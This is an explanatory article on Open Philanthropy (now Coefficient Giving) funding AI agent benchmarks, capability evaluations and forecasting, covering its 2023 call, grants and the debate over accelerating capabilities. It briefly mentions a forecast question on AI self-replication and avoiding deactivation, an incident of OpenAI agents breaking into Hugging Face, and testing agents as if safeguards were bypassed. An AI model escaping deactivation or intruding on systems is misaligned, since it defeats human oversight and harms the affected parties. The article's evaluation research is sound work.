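# Open Philanthropy's funding of AI capability evaluations, agent benchmarks and forecasts of AI's impact

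## The funder, and what it means to measure an AI system's capabilities

Coefficient Giving is an American philanthropic organisation that advises wealthy donors and directs their money to projects it selects. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Since late 2023 it has paid researchers to measure what AI systems can do, especially systems that can use a computer as well as answer questions, and to forecast how such systems will affect the world. The money has gone to test developers, panels of forecasters, experiments with human volunteers and organisations whose main work is testing or tracking AI models.

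These choices matter because Open Philanthropy is such a large funder. It gave about $400 million in 2025 to efforts to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 comparison of grantmakers in this field. The next largest funder on the list, Longview Philanthropy, gave about $60 million.

### The money and the people who direct it

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, as GiveWell (2017) explains in *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving*. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre for the study of philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz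 chose this arrangement over hiring their own foundation staff because they wanted other donors to be able to use the research. Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grantmakers, and Moskovitz is a member, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025), it presented the new name as a sign that it now works for many donors, and turned its programmes into funds that several donors can join. The change has mattered less for AI than the announcement suggests. Outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years on the organisation's advice, but most of it went to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising*. In a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the funder's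 staff expected around $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone in 2026.

In 2025, the latest full year on record, Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by more than 50% to over $1 billion, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). About a third of this went to AI. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Emily Oehlsen, the president, put 2025 funding for technical AI safety, security and training people for the field at $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. Berger's letter also gives a narrower count, for technical safety research alone, which rose from $46 million to $157 million. The *Bulletin*'s higher estimate of $400 million is based on the public grants of two of the organisation's funds, so it covers a different set of grants. None of these totals shows how much went to measurement.

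AI giving has since grown faster than the funder expected. Berger warned in March 2026 that it might not rise dramatically that year. By September, Oehlsen expected it to exceed $1 billion, with $352 million committed in August alone. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the organisation was on course to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026 and had given about $7 billion since its start.

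More money may come from the AI industry itself. Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of executives at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, though Berger rejected the idea that it is Anthropic's foundation. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. If some of that money reaches Coefficient Giving, Anthropic's co-founders could end up paying for tests of their own company's models. Coefficient Giving also has its own investments in AI and biosecurity, and has promised future equity from them to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

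Smith also noted the organisation's roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The link helped bring the organisation to AI safety early, but it has also drawn criticism from people in the industry who think fears about AI are overblown.

### How a grant comes about

The organisation compares causes by their importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), their neglectedness (how little other philanthropic money they attract) and their tractability (how much additional money would help). Within a cause, a member of staff usually finds a promising person or group and approaches them. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the next steps. The investigator writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they are interested, the investigator typically spends one to three months on the case,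 and the applicant spends about 20 hours answering questions. Senior staff then decide whether to approve the grant. The organisation sends its recommendation to a body that holds the money, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which does the legal checks and pays. In practice the staff's approval is almost always enough, because more than 99.5% of the grants they approve receive funding.

With a request for proposals (RFP), the funder reverses its usual approach. It publishes what kind of work it will pay for and how to apply, and people it doesn't know come forward. These applicants may skip the early stages of the grant process. The organisation issues RFPs only occasionally, but it did so for work on measuring AI in 2023 and 2025.

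Individual grantmakers have a good deal of freedom. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, senior staff must understand and support the case for at least half of what a program officer gives, and must be able to imagine supporting at least 90% if they knew more. The officer can give up to a tenth on their own judgement alone. By default, grantees don't have to write a formal report, and the investigator only checks in about every six months, so outsiders who want to know what a grant achieved must rely mostly on what the grantee publishes.

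### The basic terms

A capability evaluation is the whole process of measuring what an AI system can do, from the tasks and test conditions to the scoring and reporting. Test conditions can affect a model's score, much as a good driver can fail a driving test in an unfamiliar car. Clearer instructions, better tools or more attempts can all raise the score. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort spent on getting a model to show its full ability. A low score after poor elicitation is weak evidence of what the model can do.

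A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare different systems. It is like an exam that every pupil in the country sits. An exam can stop being useful for telling the best pupils apart when they all score close to full marks, which is called saturation. It can also measure the wrong thing, since a pupil who memorised last year's answers may do well without understanding the subject. Construct validity is how closely a test measures what its makers want it to measure.

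A large language model (LLM) is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. An LLM agent combines such a model with a program that carries out the actions the model chooses and reports the results back to it. If a user asks for a weekend in Lisbon, a chatbot writes an itinerary, whereas an agent searches for flights, reads the prices that the program returns, chooses a flight and fills in the booking form. The agent keeps acting and reading the results until it completes the job or stops without finishing.

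An uplift study compares people doing a task with AI help to people doing the same task without it. For example, an office could give 40 clerks the same letter of complaint to answer and let 20 of them, chosen at random, use a chatbot. Random selection matters because the clerks who would volunteer to use the chatbot may already be quicker. An uplift study measures the person and the AI together, so its result can differ from a benchmark's. A capable model gives no uplift to someone who cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, or who could have done the work just as well alone.

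In a forecasting tournament, many people assign probabilities to the same precisely worded questions, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a football team an 80% chance of winning scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it wins and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a confident forecaster has to be right fairly often to beat that score.

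### An early grant for forecasting

Open Philanthropy was interested in forecasting long before it paid anyone to test AI agents. In March 2016 it recommended a $500,000 grant for Philip Tetlock, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* reports that from 1984 to 2003 Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions on politics and economics from 284 experts. The experts often did only slightly better than chance, and they usually lost to simple rules that extended past trends. Those with the most media exposure tended to do worse than the obscure ones.

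Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. His team, the Good Judgment Project, entered a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency and easily beat the other entrants. In randomised experiments on its own forecasters, the project found that an hour of training improved accuracy, as did working in teams. The most accurate 2% became known as superforecasters, and they kept their lead in later years, which luck alone would not explain.

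Tetlock wanted to use the grant to make public debate more testable. Commentators' predictions are often too vague to check afterwards, and one of his two planned projects was meant to turn them into numerical forecasts. Open Philanthropy called the grant speculative and made a numerical forecast of its own, giving a 50% chance that the project would convert at least five more predictions by the end of 2016. Forecasting later became a separate funding area, with a Forecasting Fund that the organisation has since closed.

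### How researchers measured AI in 2023

In 2023 most benchmarks for language models were sets of questions. MMLU, a widely used one from 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and a program can score the answers without human judgement. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, did well on such tests, but its scores did not show how much work it could do unaided.

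Agents had only just appeared. AutoGPT, a free program released in the spring of that year, used GPT-4 to break a user's goal into steps and tried to carry them out with tools such as web search. It attracted a great deal of attention but often got stuck in loops.

Exam marks are a poor guide to performance on long jobs because errors compound over many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and a job takes 20 steps with no chance to correct a mistake. The model then finishes 0.95²⁰ of such jobs, or about 36%. At 99% accuracy per step, it finishes about 82%. These figures are rough, since real agents can sometimes notice and fix their errors, but they suggest that a small gain on a question set could determine whether a model is useful for long jobs.

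In *Two New Requests for Proposals*, Ajeya Cotra (2023), then on Open Philanthropy's staff, described two camps of experts. One expected AI to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within decades. The other thought the abilities of language models were overstated and expected AI to have a modest impact before it hit fundamental limits. Cotra argued that agents that worked well could have much wider uses than chatbots, and pose wider risks, because they carry out plans as well as write them. Question sets could do little to settle the dispute, since a sceptic could accept every score and still doubt that the model could do a day's work. Much as it had reasoned about Tetlock's pundits, Open Philanthropy looked for questions on which the two camps would expect different answers and offered to pay people to answer them. It issued two calls for proposals, one for benchmarks of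 LLM agents and one for other research on the effects of language models.

### Main events, 2016 to 2026

- March 2016: Open Philanthropy recommends $500,000 for Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting.
- June 2017: Open Philanthropy becomes independent of GiveWell.
- 2022: Experts and superforecasters take part in a tournament on AI and other large-scale risks.
- 10 November 2023: Open Philanthropy opens its two calls on the capabilities and impacts of language models.
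- Summer 2024: Researchers publish LAB-Bench, on biology, and Cybench, on computer security, two benchmarks with Open Philanthropy money behind them.
- 2025: Open Philanthropy opens a call for better capability evaluations.
- 18 November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- By 19 December 2025: Coefficient Giving opens a call for projects that use AI to improve forecasting, as Klemin (2025), in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*, reports.
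- 12 March 2026: Alexander Berger reports that giving passed $1 billion in 2025.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and OpenAI later brings in Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, to help analyse the breach.
- August 2026: Coefficient Giving commits $352 million to AI safety in a single month.
- September 2026: Coefficient Giving launches Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new AI safety initiatives, and announces a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.
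- Autumn 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading.

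## The 2023 call for benchmarks of AI agents

Open Philanthropy opened its call for benchmarks of LLM agents on 10 November 2023 and closed it on 26 July 2024, after funding $25 million in grants. Ajeya Cotra wrote most of the text, working with Max Nadeau and Isabel Juniewicz. Open Philanthropy offered between $300,000 and $3 million per project, over six months to two years, to anyone who could make a good case, including academics, non-profits and individuals. Companies could also apply, but only for grants restricted to a particular project.

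In April 2024 Open Philanthropy replaced its original application form with an expression of interest of at most 300 words, and it tried to respond within two weeks. Anthropic promised grantees free use of its latest released model. OpenAI said it would consider raising grantees' usage limits but did not offer them lower prices.

### Why the existing benchmarks could not settle the argument

Cotra's two camps disagreed about whether agents would outperform professionals at almost everything, which some experts expected within five to twenty years. In the call, Open Philanthropy argued that almost no existing benchmark could change either side's mind. Most benchmarks were sets of self-contained questions. A few tested agents in video games or text adventures, but nobody knew what skill at a game implied about skill at a job. Most of the others gave agents small tasks on the web. An agent could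 complete all 812 tasks in WebArena perfectly, for example, and still be far from able to run an office, since they involve things like cancelling an order or finding the cafés closest to a university library.

Open Philanthropy had some evidence for this from the 2022 forecasting tournament. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 7.5% among the third of participants most worried about AI and 0.01% among the least worried third. Yet both groups expected almost the same AI test scores by 2030, about 87% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and about 89% on MMLU, so scores that matched these forecasts would have given neither group a reason to change its mind.

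People did disagree on a harder question in a follow-up project, which was whether an evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The median answer was 28.3% among the worried experts and 1% among the sceptics. The sceptics also said they would become more concerned if an evaluator reached that conclusion. This evidence comes from only one question, and the funder called it preliminary, but it suggests what a useful test would look like.

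The benchmarks had to help researchers predict three extreme capabilities:

- replacing or outperforming people in professions that make up a large share of the labour market;
- causing destruction on a large scale if someone directed an agent to do so, for instance by stealing billions of dollars, killing thousands of people or spreading biological weapons;
- greatly speeding up research and development, above all research on AI itself.

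Nobody can safely test the second of these directly, and a direct test of the others would come too late to be a warning. So Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks whose results people could extrapolate.

It thought a great deal of policy depended on the answer. If agents were about to surpass humans at everything, even a global ban on developing the most advanced models might be justified. If the technology was mostly hype, such a ban would be a huge overreach. If the truth was in between, governments would need to know which abilities to expect so they could write narrower rules.

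### The three criteria

The funder called its criteria the "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

Open Philanthropy explained construct validity with the example of an interviewer who measures well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. Unhappy people may say they are satisfied because it sounds better, so the measure can be high when well-being is low. For agent benchmarks, Open Philanthropy preferred tasks from real professions, in settings as close as possible to the real ones. It would consider a game only if the applicant could explain why the score should matter outside it.

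However, the call set an extremely demanding standard, which was that the benchmark should capture how much impact agents would have on the world in the near future. The slides for a webinar on 29 November 2023, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, define the standard more modestly, saying that a benchmark should measure the skill it claims to measure. This seems more achievable. A good test of bookkeeping can show that an agent keeps books well, but the effect on bookkeepers also depends on prices, the law and whether clients trust the result.

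Ideally, a wide range of researchers would agree that an agent able to do a consequential task would have a massive economic impact or pose massive risks. Open Philanthropy cited AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to ask an AI system to make a million dollars. In practice, it asked only that the hardest tasks take a typical expert in a fairly common and well-paid profession at least a few hours, and it warned that it might fund some benchmarks that fell short of even this. This standard is much lower than the ideal, since many tasks that take an expert a few hours would not transform the economy if a machine did them.

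The third criterion was that scores should rise fairly smoothly as models improve. Scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50%, so those benchmarks gave little warning before models gained the ability. Open Philanthropy said it did not know how to prevent such jumps, but suggested giving partial credit, mixing easy and hard tasks, and choosing tasks with no obvious maximum score, such as making a piece of software run better.

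### What it would give up

To get these properties, Open Philanthropy was willing to give up several others that benchmark designers usually want. A single task could take hours and cost thousands of dollars to run, human judges could do the scoring, and the same agent could get different results on different days. One example was a dinner for four, including one vegetarian, on a fixed budget and with two hours to prepare. The agent would order the ingredients online, hire a cook through another website and tell the cook what to do. This task has no answer key, and the quality of the meal might vary with the cook.

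Open Philanthropy would also accept benchmarks with only ten or twenty tasks, because realistic and difficult tasks are hard to build. Scores on such small benchmarks are noisier. If an agent succeeds at a proportion *p* of all the tasks of some kind, and the designers draw *n* of them at random, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an agent that succeeds half the time, this is about 16 percentage points with ten tasks and less than 2 points with WebArena's 812. If an old model scores 40% on a ten-task benchmark and a new one scores 60%, the difference may therefore be due to chance. Running each task many times would average out the agent's inconsistency, but it would not help if the ten tasks happened to suit one model.

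The funder pointed applicants to free tools from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, including a standard format that lets different groups share tasks. The funder also disclosed that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. Christiano no longer worked for either organisation.

### What it would not fund

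Every project had to produce a set of tasks and the results of at least one agent on them. Open Philanthropy ruled out projects whose main aim was to build better agents, though grantees could improve an agent so that they had something to test. This exclusion partly addressed a concern that benchmarks would speed up dangerous AI. Cotra had surveyed researchers about that concern before the launch.

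This limit is in tension with the funder's hope that a low score would reassure people. A low score offers little reassurance unless researchers have worked hard to elicit the agent's best performance. Beyond some point, that work is the same as building a better agent, and the funder left grantees to decide where that point was.

It also excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, and tests of their values, ethics or fairness. Both exclusions appeared in some form on the webinar slides, and the funder spelled them out in the call itself on 28 April 2024. An agent's refusal to break into a computer doesn't show whether it could, and the funder wanted to know how competent agents are when they don't refuse. A high score on one of these benchmarks therefore shows what an agent could do if someone got past its safeguards, not how dangerous the product is as sold.

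The call also excluded ordinary question-and-answer tests and useful applications such as tools for doctors. Surveys, forecasts and experiments with human workers belonged under the other call, which opened the same day.

### A five-hour task, scored three ways

An accountant might take five hours to reconcile a small company's books for one quarter. She would spend 30 minutes exporting the bank statements and the ledger, 90 minutes matching the transactions, 90 minutes tracing any mismatches through invoices and emails, 30 minutes entering the corrections and 60 minutes writing a note to the owner explaining what went wrong.

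This accounting task has good construct validity because accountants do it in their jobs. Its validity would be lower if the designers tidied up the invoices or used a published set of books that was in the model's training data. An agent could also fail for a reason unrelated to its accounting ability, such as the test's accounting program repeatedly logging it out.

The task is less clearly consequential. It passes the working rule, since accountancy is a common, well-paid profession and the task takes five hours, which is more than a few. But few sceptics would conclude from one reconciliation that agents were about to replace accountants. To persuade them, a designer would need a harder task at the top of the scale, such as keeping a company's books for a year with nobody checking.

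The task does badly on continuity if it is scored pass-or-fail. If an agent has the same chance *p* of getting each of the five stages right and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes the job with probability *p*⁵. If the scorers instead give credit for each stage completed before the first mistake, in proportion to the accountant's time (10%, 30%, 30%, 10% and 20%), the average score is 0.1*p* + 0.3*p*² + 0.3*p*³ + 0.1*p*⁴ + 0.2*p*⁵.

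| Chance of getting each stage right | Average score, pass or fail | Average score, partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 50% | 3% | 18% |
| 70% | 17% | 38% |
| 90% | 59% | 74% |

Under pass-or-fail scoring, the improvement from 30% to 50% barely changes the score. Scores would stay close to zero for several generations of models and then leap to 59%, much like the jumps that worried the funder. Partial credit reveals progress earlier. Open Philanthropy also suggested starting an agent with part of the work already done. If the testers did this for all five stages, giving the agent correct earlier work each time, its average score would equal the percentage in the left-hand column and would rise in step with its ability.

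Including shorter tasks is another way to spread out the scores. A benchmark might have ten accounting tasks, two each at ten minutes, half an hour, one hour, two hours and five hours. An agent that can handle tasks of up to half an hour would score 40%, and a successor that can handle an hour would score 60%. Both would score zero if the benchmark had only five-hour tasks.

One problem with partial credit is that the owner has little use for 70% of a reconciliation. An agent that matches the transactions and finds the errors but enters the wrong corrections earns most of the marks, even though it may leave the books worse than before. The time weights are also somewhat arbitrary. I expect careful designers to publish both the partial and full scores, because the partial score shows trends better and the full score is closer to what an employer would pay for.

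### Where the money went

The grants database and the websites that copy it link 18 grants to this call. Most of the grants have a page on Good Ventures' website, and some of the dates come from its list *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*. Two entries also rely on Longterm Wiki, which reproduces the funder's records. Its page *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark* links an $880,000 grant to the call, and Longterm Wiki (2026) gives the date of the Boston University grant.

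| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose of the benchmark or project | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | March 2024 | Biology research and development | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University (Percy Liang) | $2,937,000 | July 2024 | Cybersecurity, especially attack | Good Ventures |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | July 2024 | Cyber operations | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland | $1,721,079 | October 2024 | Cybersecurity | Good Ventures |
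| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | July 2024 | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | August 2024 | Speeding up AI research | Good Ventures |
| Princeton University (Karthik Narasimhan) | $1,045,620 | May 2024 | Software engineering | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | $880,000 | Not given | Ideas for machine learning research | Open Philanthropy |
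| Princeton University (Arvind Narayanan) | $863,143 | September 2024 | AI research and development | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Illinois Foundation (Daniel Kang) | $800,000 | January 2024 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |
| Boston University | $756,396 | July 2024 | Academic machine learning research | Open Philanthropy |
| University of California, Berkeley | $739,866 | August 2024 | Software engineering | Good Ventures |
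| University of Oxford | $622,167 | September 2024 | Replicating papers in computational science | Good Ventures |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $547,452 | March 2024 | Web tasks of software engineers, managers and accountants | Good Ventures |
| Cambridge in America | $517,693 | July 2024 | Data science | Good Ventures |
| Straumli | $400,000 | Not given | Cyberattack | Open Philanthropy |
| Daniel Kang | $265,000 | April 2025 | Hacking, a follow-up grant | Good Ventures |
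| Forecasting Research Institute | $100,000 | Not given | Forecasting, with Jacob Steinhardt's lab | Good Ventures |
| Total | $19,971,516 | | | |

Computer security received the most, with six grants worth $8.2 million, or 41% of the total. Six projects on scientific and AI research received $5.9 million, and biology received $2.9 million in a single grant. Only $2.9 million went to software engineering, data science and office work, although replacing people in large professions was at the top of the funder's list of extreme capabilities. Medicine and mathematics, which the webinar slides had suggested along with hacking, do not appear in the table. This may reflect who applied more than what the funder wanted.

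The largest grant went to FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds the kind of system it was paid to measure. It aims to create semi-autonomous AI scientists, according to Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*. The rules excluded projects to build better agents, but applicants were free to build them with other money. People who build such systems probably know best where the systems fail, but they also gain from having a good test to improve against.

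The grants in the table add up to about $5 million less than the $25 million that Open Philanthropy announced when it closed the call in July 2024. The true gap is probably larger, because some of the grants came later. Kang's follow-up grant is from April 2025, and without it the gap is $5.3 million. Five more grants are dated between August and October 2024. The announced total may have included some of these, because Open Philanthropy said that money usually arrived four to six weeks after a conditional approval. If it included none of them, the gap is $10.3 million.

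Some of the missing money may be in the database under a different label, or with no label. Open Philanthropy's page for the $880,000 Stanford grant does not mention the call, and only the copied record links the grant to it. CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, announced in *Alexandru Marcoci awarded funding* (2024) that Marcoci had won money from the benchmark programme. He planned to work with Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa on whether language models can check if research findings reproduce. The related grant in the database is $174,112 to Ottawa for Brodeur's "replication games", which Open Philanthropy lists under the other 2023 call. It is unclear whether this is the same award, and even if it is, it would fill only a small part of the gap. When Open Philanthropy announced the $25 million, it linked to examples of its grants rather than a full list.

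## Does measuring capabilities speed them up? The survey before the launch and the objections after it

A test that shows what AI agents can do may also help people build better ones. A good result on a realistic task might show investors a product worth paying for, and a good benchmark lets engineers see quickly whether a change has improved a model. Ajeya Cotra expected both effects, and she thought bringing very powerful AI closer was harmful in itself because the world was not ready for it. She still believed the two calls would do more good than harm. In September 2023, two months before the launch, she asked 47 people whether they agreed.

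### Why she asked

Cotra was worried about the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group of people who all want the common good, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. If they all act on their own judgement, someone will take the action more often than is best, because only one person has to overrate it.

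Suppose a project would do harm, and ten funders could each pay for it. Each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good project. The chance that at least one pays is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If they agreed to fund it only when at least six were in favour, the chance would fall to about 1 in 7,000.

This works only if the funders make their mistakes independently. If all ten believe the same bad argument, a vote offers almost no protection. A vote can also block a good project whose value only one funder has noticed. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should lean towards the group's view. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede history does not clearly support it.

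### What the 30 respondents thought

Cotra wrote to relatively senior people who had worked full time for several years on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. She tried to cover the main schools of thought and to include academics, policy experts, staff of AI companies and people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism. She sent them a page on the risks and benefits and a four-page draft describing the work she hoped to fund. She was then planning a single call for proposals, but later split it into two.

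Thirty people replied. The last column of the table is a stress test, which treats everyone who did not reply as an opponent.

| View of the call | People | Share of the 30 who replied | Share of all 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 11 | 37% | 23% |
| Lean positive | 14 | 47% | 30% |
| No idea | 4 | 13% | 9% |
| Lean negative | 1 | 3% | 2% |
| Negative | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| No reply, counted as opposed | 17 | | 36% |

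Cotra wanted to know whether a majority of informed people would stop her if they could. They would not, even if everyone who stayed silent or had no idea is counted as opposed. The 17 who stayed silent and the one who leaned negative make up 38% of the 47, and adding the four with no idea brings the total to 47%, which leaves supporters with a narrow majority of 53%. It's very unlikely that all 17 were opposed, so non-response is not the survey's main weakness.

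Many of the supporters had doubts, though. When Cotra asked for their first instinct, 16 people liked the idea and 11 felt torn. People were also told to ignore opportunity cost when answering the main question, so a positive answer did not mean this was the best use of the money. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the firmest supporters, thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time.

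### How much a friendly sample can settle

After Cotra published the results, one commenter objected that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra chose the sample herself, and her email began by saying that she wanted to launch the call. The replies were not anonymous, and she had a lot of influence over funding in the field, so anyone who hoped for a grant had a reason to agree with her.

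Seventeen respondents let Cotra name them, and the list gives this objection some support. It includes her husband, Paul Christiano, two of her colleagues at Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser and Claire Zabel, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and Nick Bostrom, who helped describe the unilateralist's curse. Of the 30 respondents, 25 rated the independence of their views at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, but people who reach their views independently can still share the assumptions of a small field.

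The choice of sample could also have worked against Cotra, because people who work on existential risk are more likely than most to think that faster AI progress is dangerous. She found one opponent among them, and should have found more if the acceleration argument were obviously decisive.

A count of votes also leaves out how much each person thinks is at stake. If 25 people expect a project to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and one person expects it to raise the risk by 5 points, the vote is 25 to 1 in favour. But on average they expect the project to raise the risk by about 0.1 points. Cotra also could not learn from a vote whether engineers would train models on the benchmarks she paid for. The survey is reasonable evidence that she was not acting against her own community's views, but weak evidence that those views were right.

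### The case for accepting some acceleration

Cotra told the respondents that she expected the work to shorten the time until AI surpassed humans, but she thought two benefits outweighed this. Better measurements could convince people that AI was close to surpassing humans, if it was. They would also let precautions be tied to capabilities, for example by requiring a company to tighten its security once its model could break into well-defended computers. Researchers call such a promise an if-then commitment, and it is of little use if nobody can tell when the condition has been met.

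She had reason to think people were misjudging the pace of AI progress. In 2021, professional forecasters expected that AI would not solve half the problems in MATH, the set of competition problems, until 2025. AI reached that score in mid-2022.

Christiano had published a fuller version of the argument that summer. He argued that if companies spent billions of dollars on larger language models and only millions on turning them into agents, easy improvements to agents would accumulate until someone made them all at once. Making some of them early would leave fewer for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would be offset by about half a day of slower progress later. He thought the later time was more valuable because more people would be working on the risks by then. His "wild guess" was that sharing information about capabilities did five to ten times as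 much good as harm. He also warned against speeding up agents deliberately.

Part of Christiano's case was that agents would be fairly safe because they work in steps a person can read. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed. He expected developers to train agents on complicated tasks from start to finish and reward them for the outcome, which would make their reasoning harder to check. Christiano thought this kind of training would affect agents' performance only marginally.

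Another commenter worried that companies would compete for the best score on tests of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the highest score that any model achieved on each task. The public would learn how capable AI had become, and no company could advertise that it was in the lead. But outsiders couldn't tell which company needed to take precautions.

### The objections of Soares and Habryka

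Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, answered "No idea". He worried less that the work would speed up capabilities than that it would not help. He saw a good chance that evaluations would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. He thought even a good evaluation might achieve little, because he knew of no workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities arrived. He expected people to either carry on regardless or realise they were in deep trouble and slow down sharply. He wanted effort to go into hard limits on capabilities straight away.

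This is central to Cotra's argument because she had already conceded the downside. If nobody acts on the measurements, they have almost no benefit, and even a slight acceleration outweighs it. A survey of researchers could not show whether companies and governments act on them.

Habryka leaned positive, but thought it would be bad if the call funded something like a $5 million project to train an advanced model on a wide variety of game environments. He thought smaller training runs, costing less than about $1 million, were probably fine. Jonathan Uesato was confident that the call was good, and even more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities, because they focus on safety and do less to advance AI in general.

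### The complaint about two grants

The argument resumed once Open Philanthropy began to announce grants. On 12 July 2024, defun (2024), a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who build agents. Karthik Narasimhan, who led the Princeton project on software engineering, described his goal as building intelligent agents that learn from experience and human knowledge. Graham Neubig, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main product was an open-source agent for writing software.

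Open Philanthropy had anticipated this. In the November 2023 webinar, as defun noted, Max Nadeau said that grantees would often put some effort into building a capable agent, because a benchmark has to show what existing models can do. He expected most of the effort to go into measurement. The slides for the same event, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, add that grantees could reduce the risk in some cases by not releasing a benchmark. That would keep it out of training data, but it would also stop outsiders, whom the funder hoped to convince, from checking the results.

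The most careful reply to defun came from a commenter, Owen. He thought it could be right to fund someone who does both helpful and harmful work, as long as the money pays for the helpful part. He considered benchmarks a good case because it is unusually easy to check whether the grantee did the work. He added that a grant might even draw a researcher's attention away from building agents. He accepted that a benchmark gives developers something to aim at, but argued that without this one they would probably aim at another, while people trying to understand AI would have nothing comparable to learn from.

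Owen's argument is only partly convincing. Open Philanthropy launched the call because almost no existing benchmark measured difficult, realistic work. If that was true, developers who wanted agents to do such work also had few other benchmarks to aim for. Features such as realistic tasks and scores that rise steadily with ability make a benchmark persuasive to sceptics, but also useful to engineers.

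However, the funder had offered to give up some features that matter a great deal for training. Training an agent takes thousands of tasks that a computer can score cheaply. A benchmark of ten tasks, each costing thousands of dollars and marked by human judges, would be almost useless for training. The dinner party that Open Philanthropy suggested as a task is therefore much less of a worry than a large set of programming problems.

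Commenters also discussed the cost of the grants. Defun compared them with a job at Epoch AI, which was offering about $100,000 for six months' work leading a mathematics benchmark. Owen thought the grants looked expensive next to the salaries of the people doing the main work, but normal for academic research. He was mildly sceptical overall because he suspected that most projects of this type end up underwhelming. Another commenter hoped the money would draw academics into AI safety, and thought it would probably not be worthwhile if it led to only one extra person working in the field a year later, but almost certainly would be if it led to ten.

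### From benchmark to training material

Software engineering offers the best evidence on who was right, because a computer can check the work. SWE-bench, a benchmark that Narasimhan and others published in October 2023, gives an agent a real program and a bug report. The agent edits the code, and tests check whether the bug is fixed. Developers can use the same setup to train a model. They let a strong agent attempt thousands of similar bugs, keep the attempts that pass the tests, and train a weaker model to imitate them.

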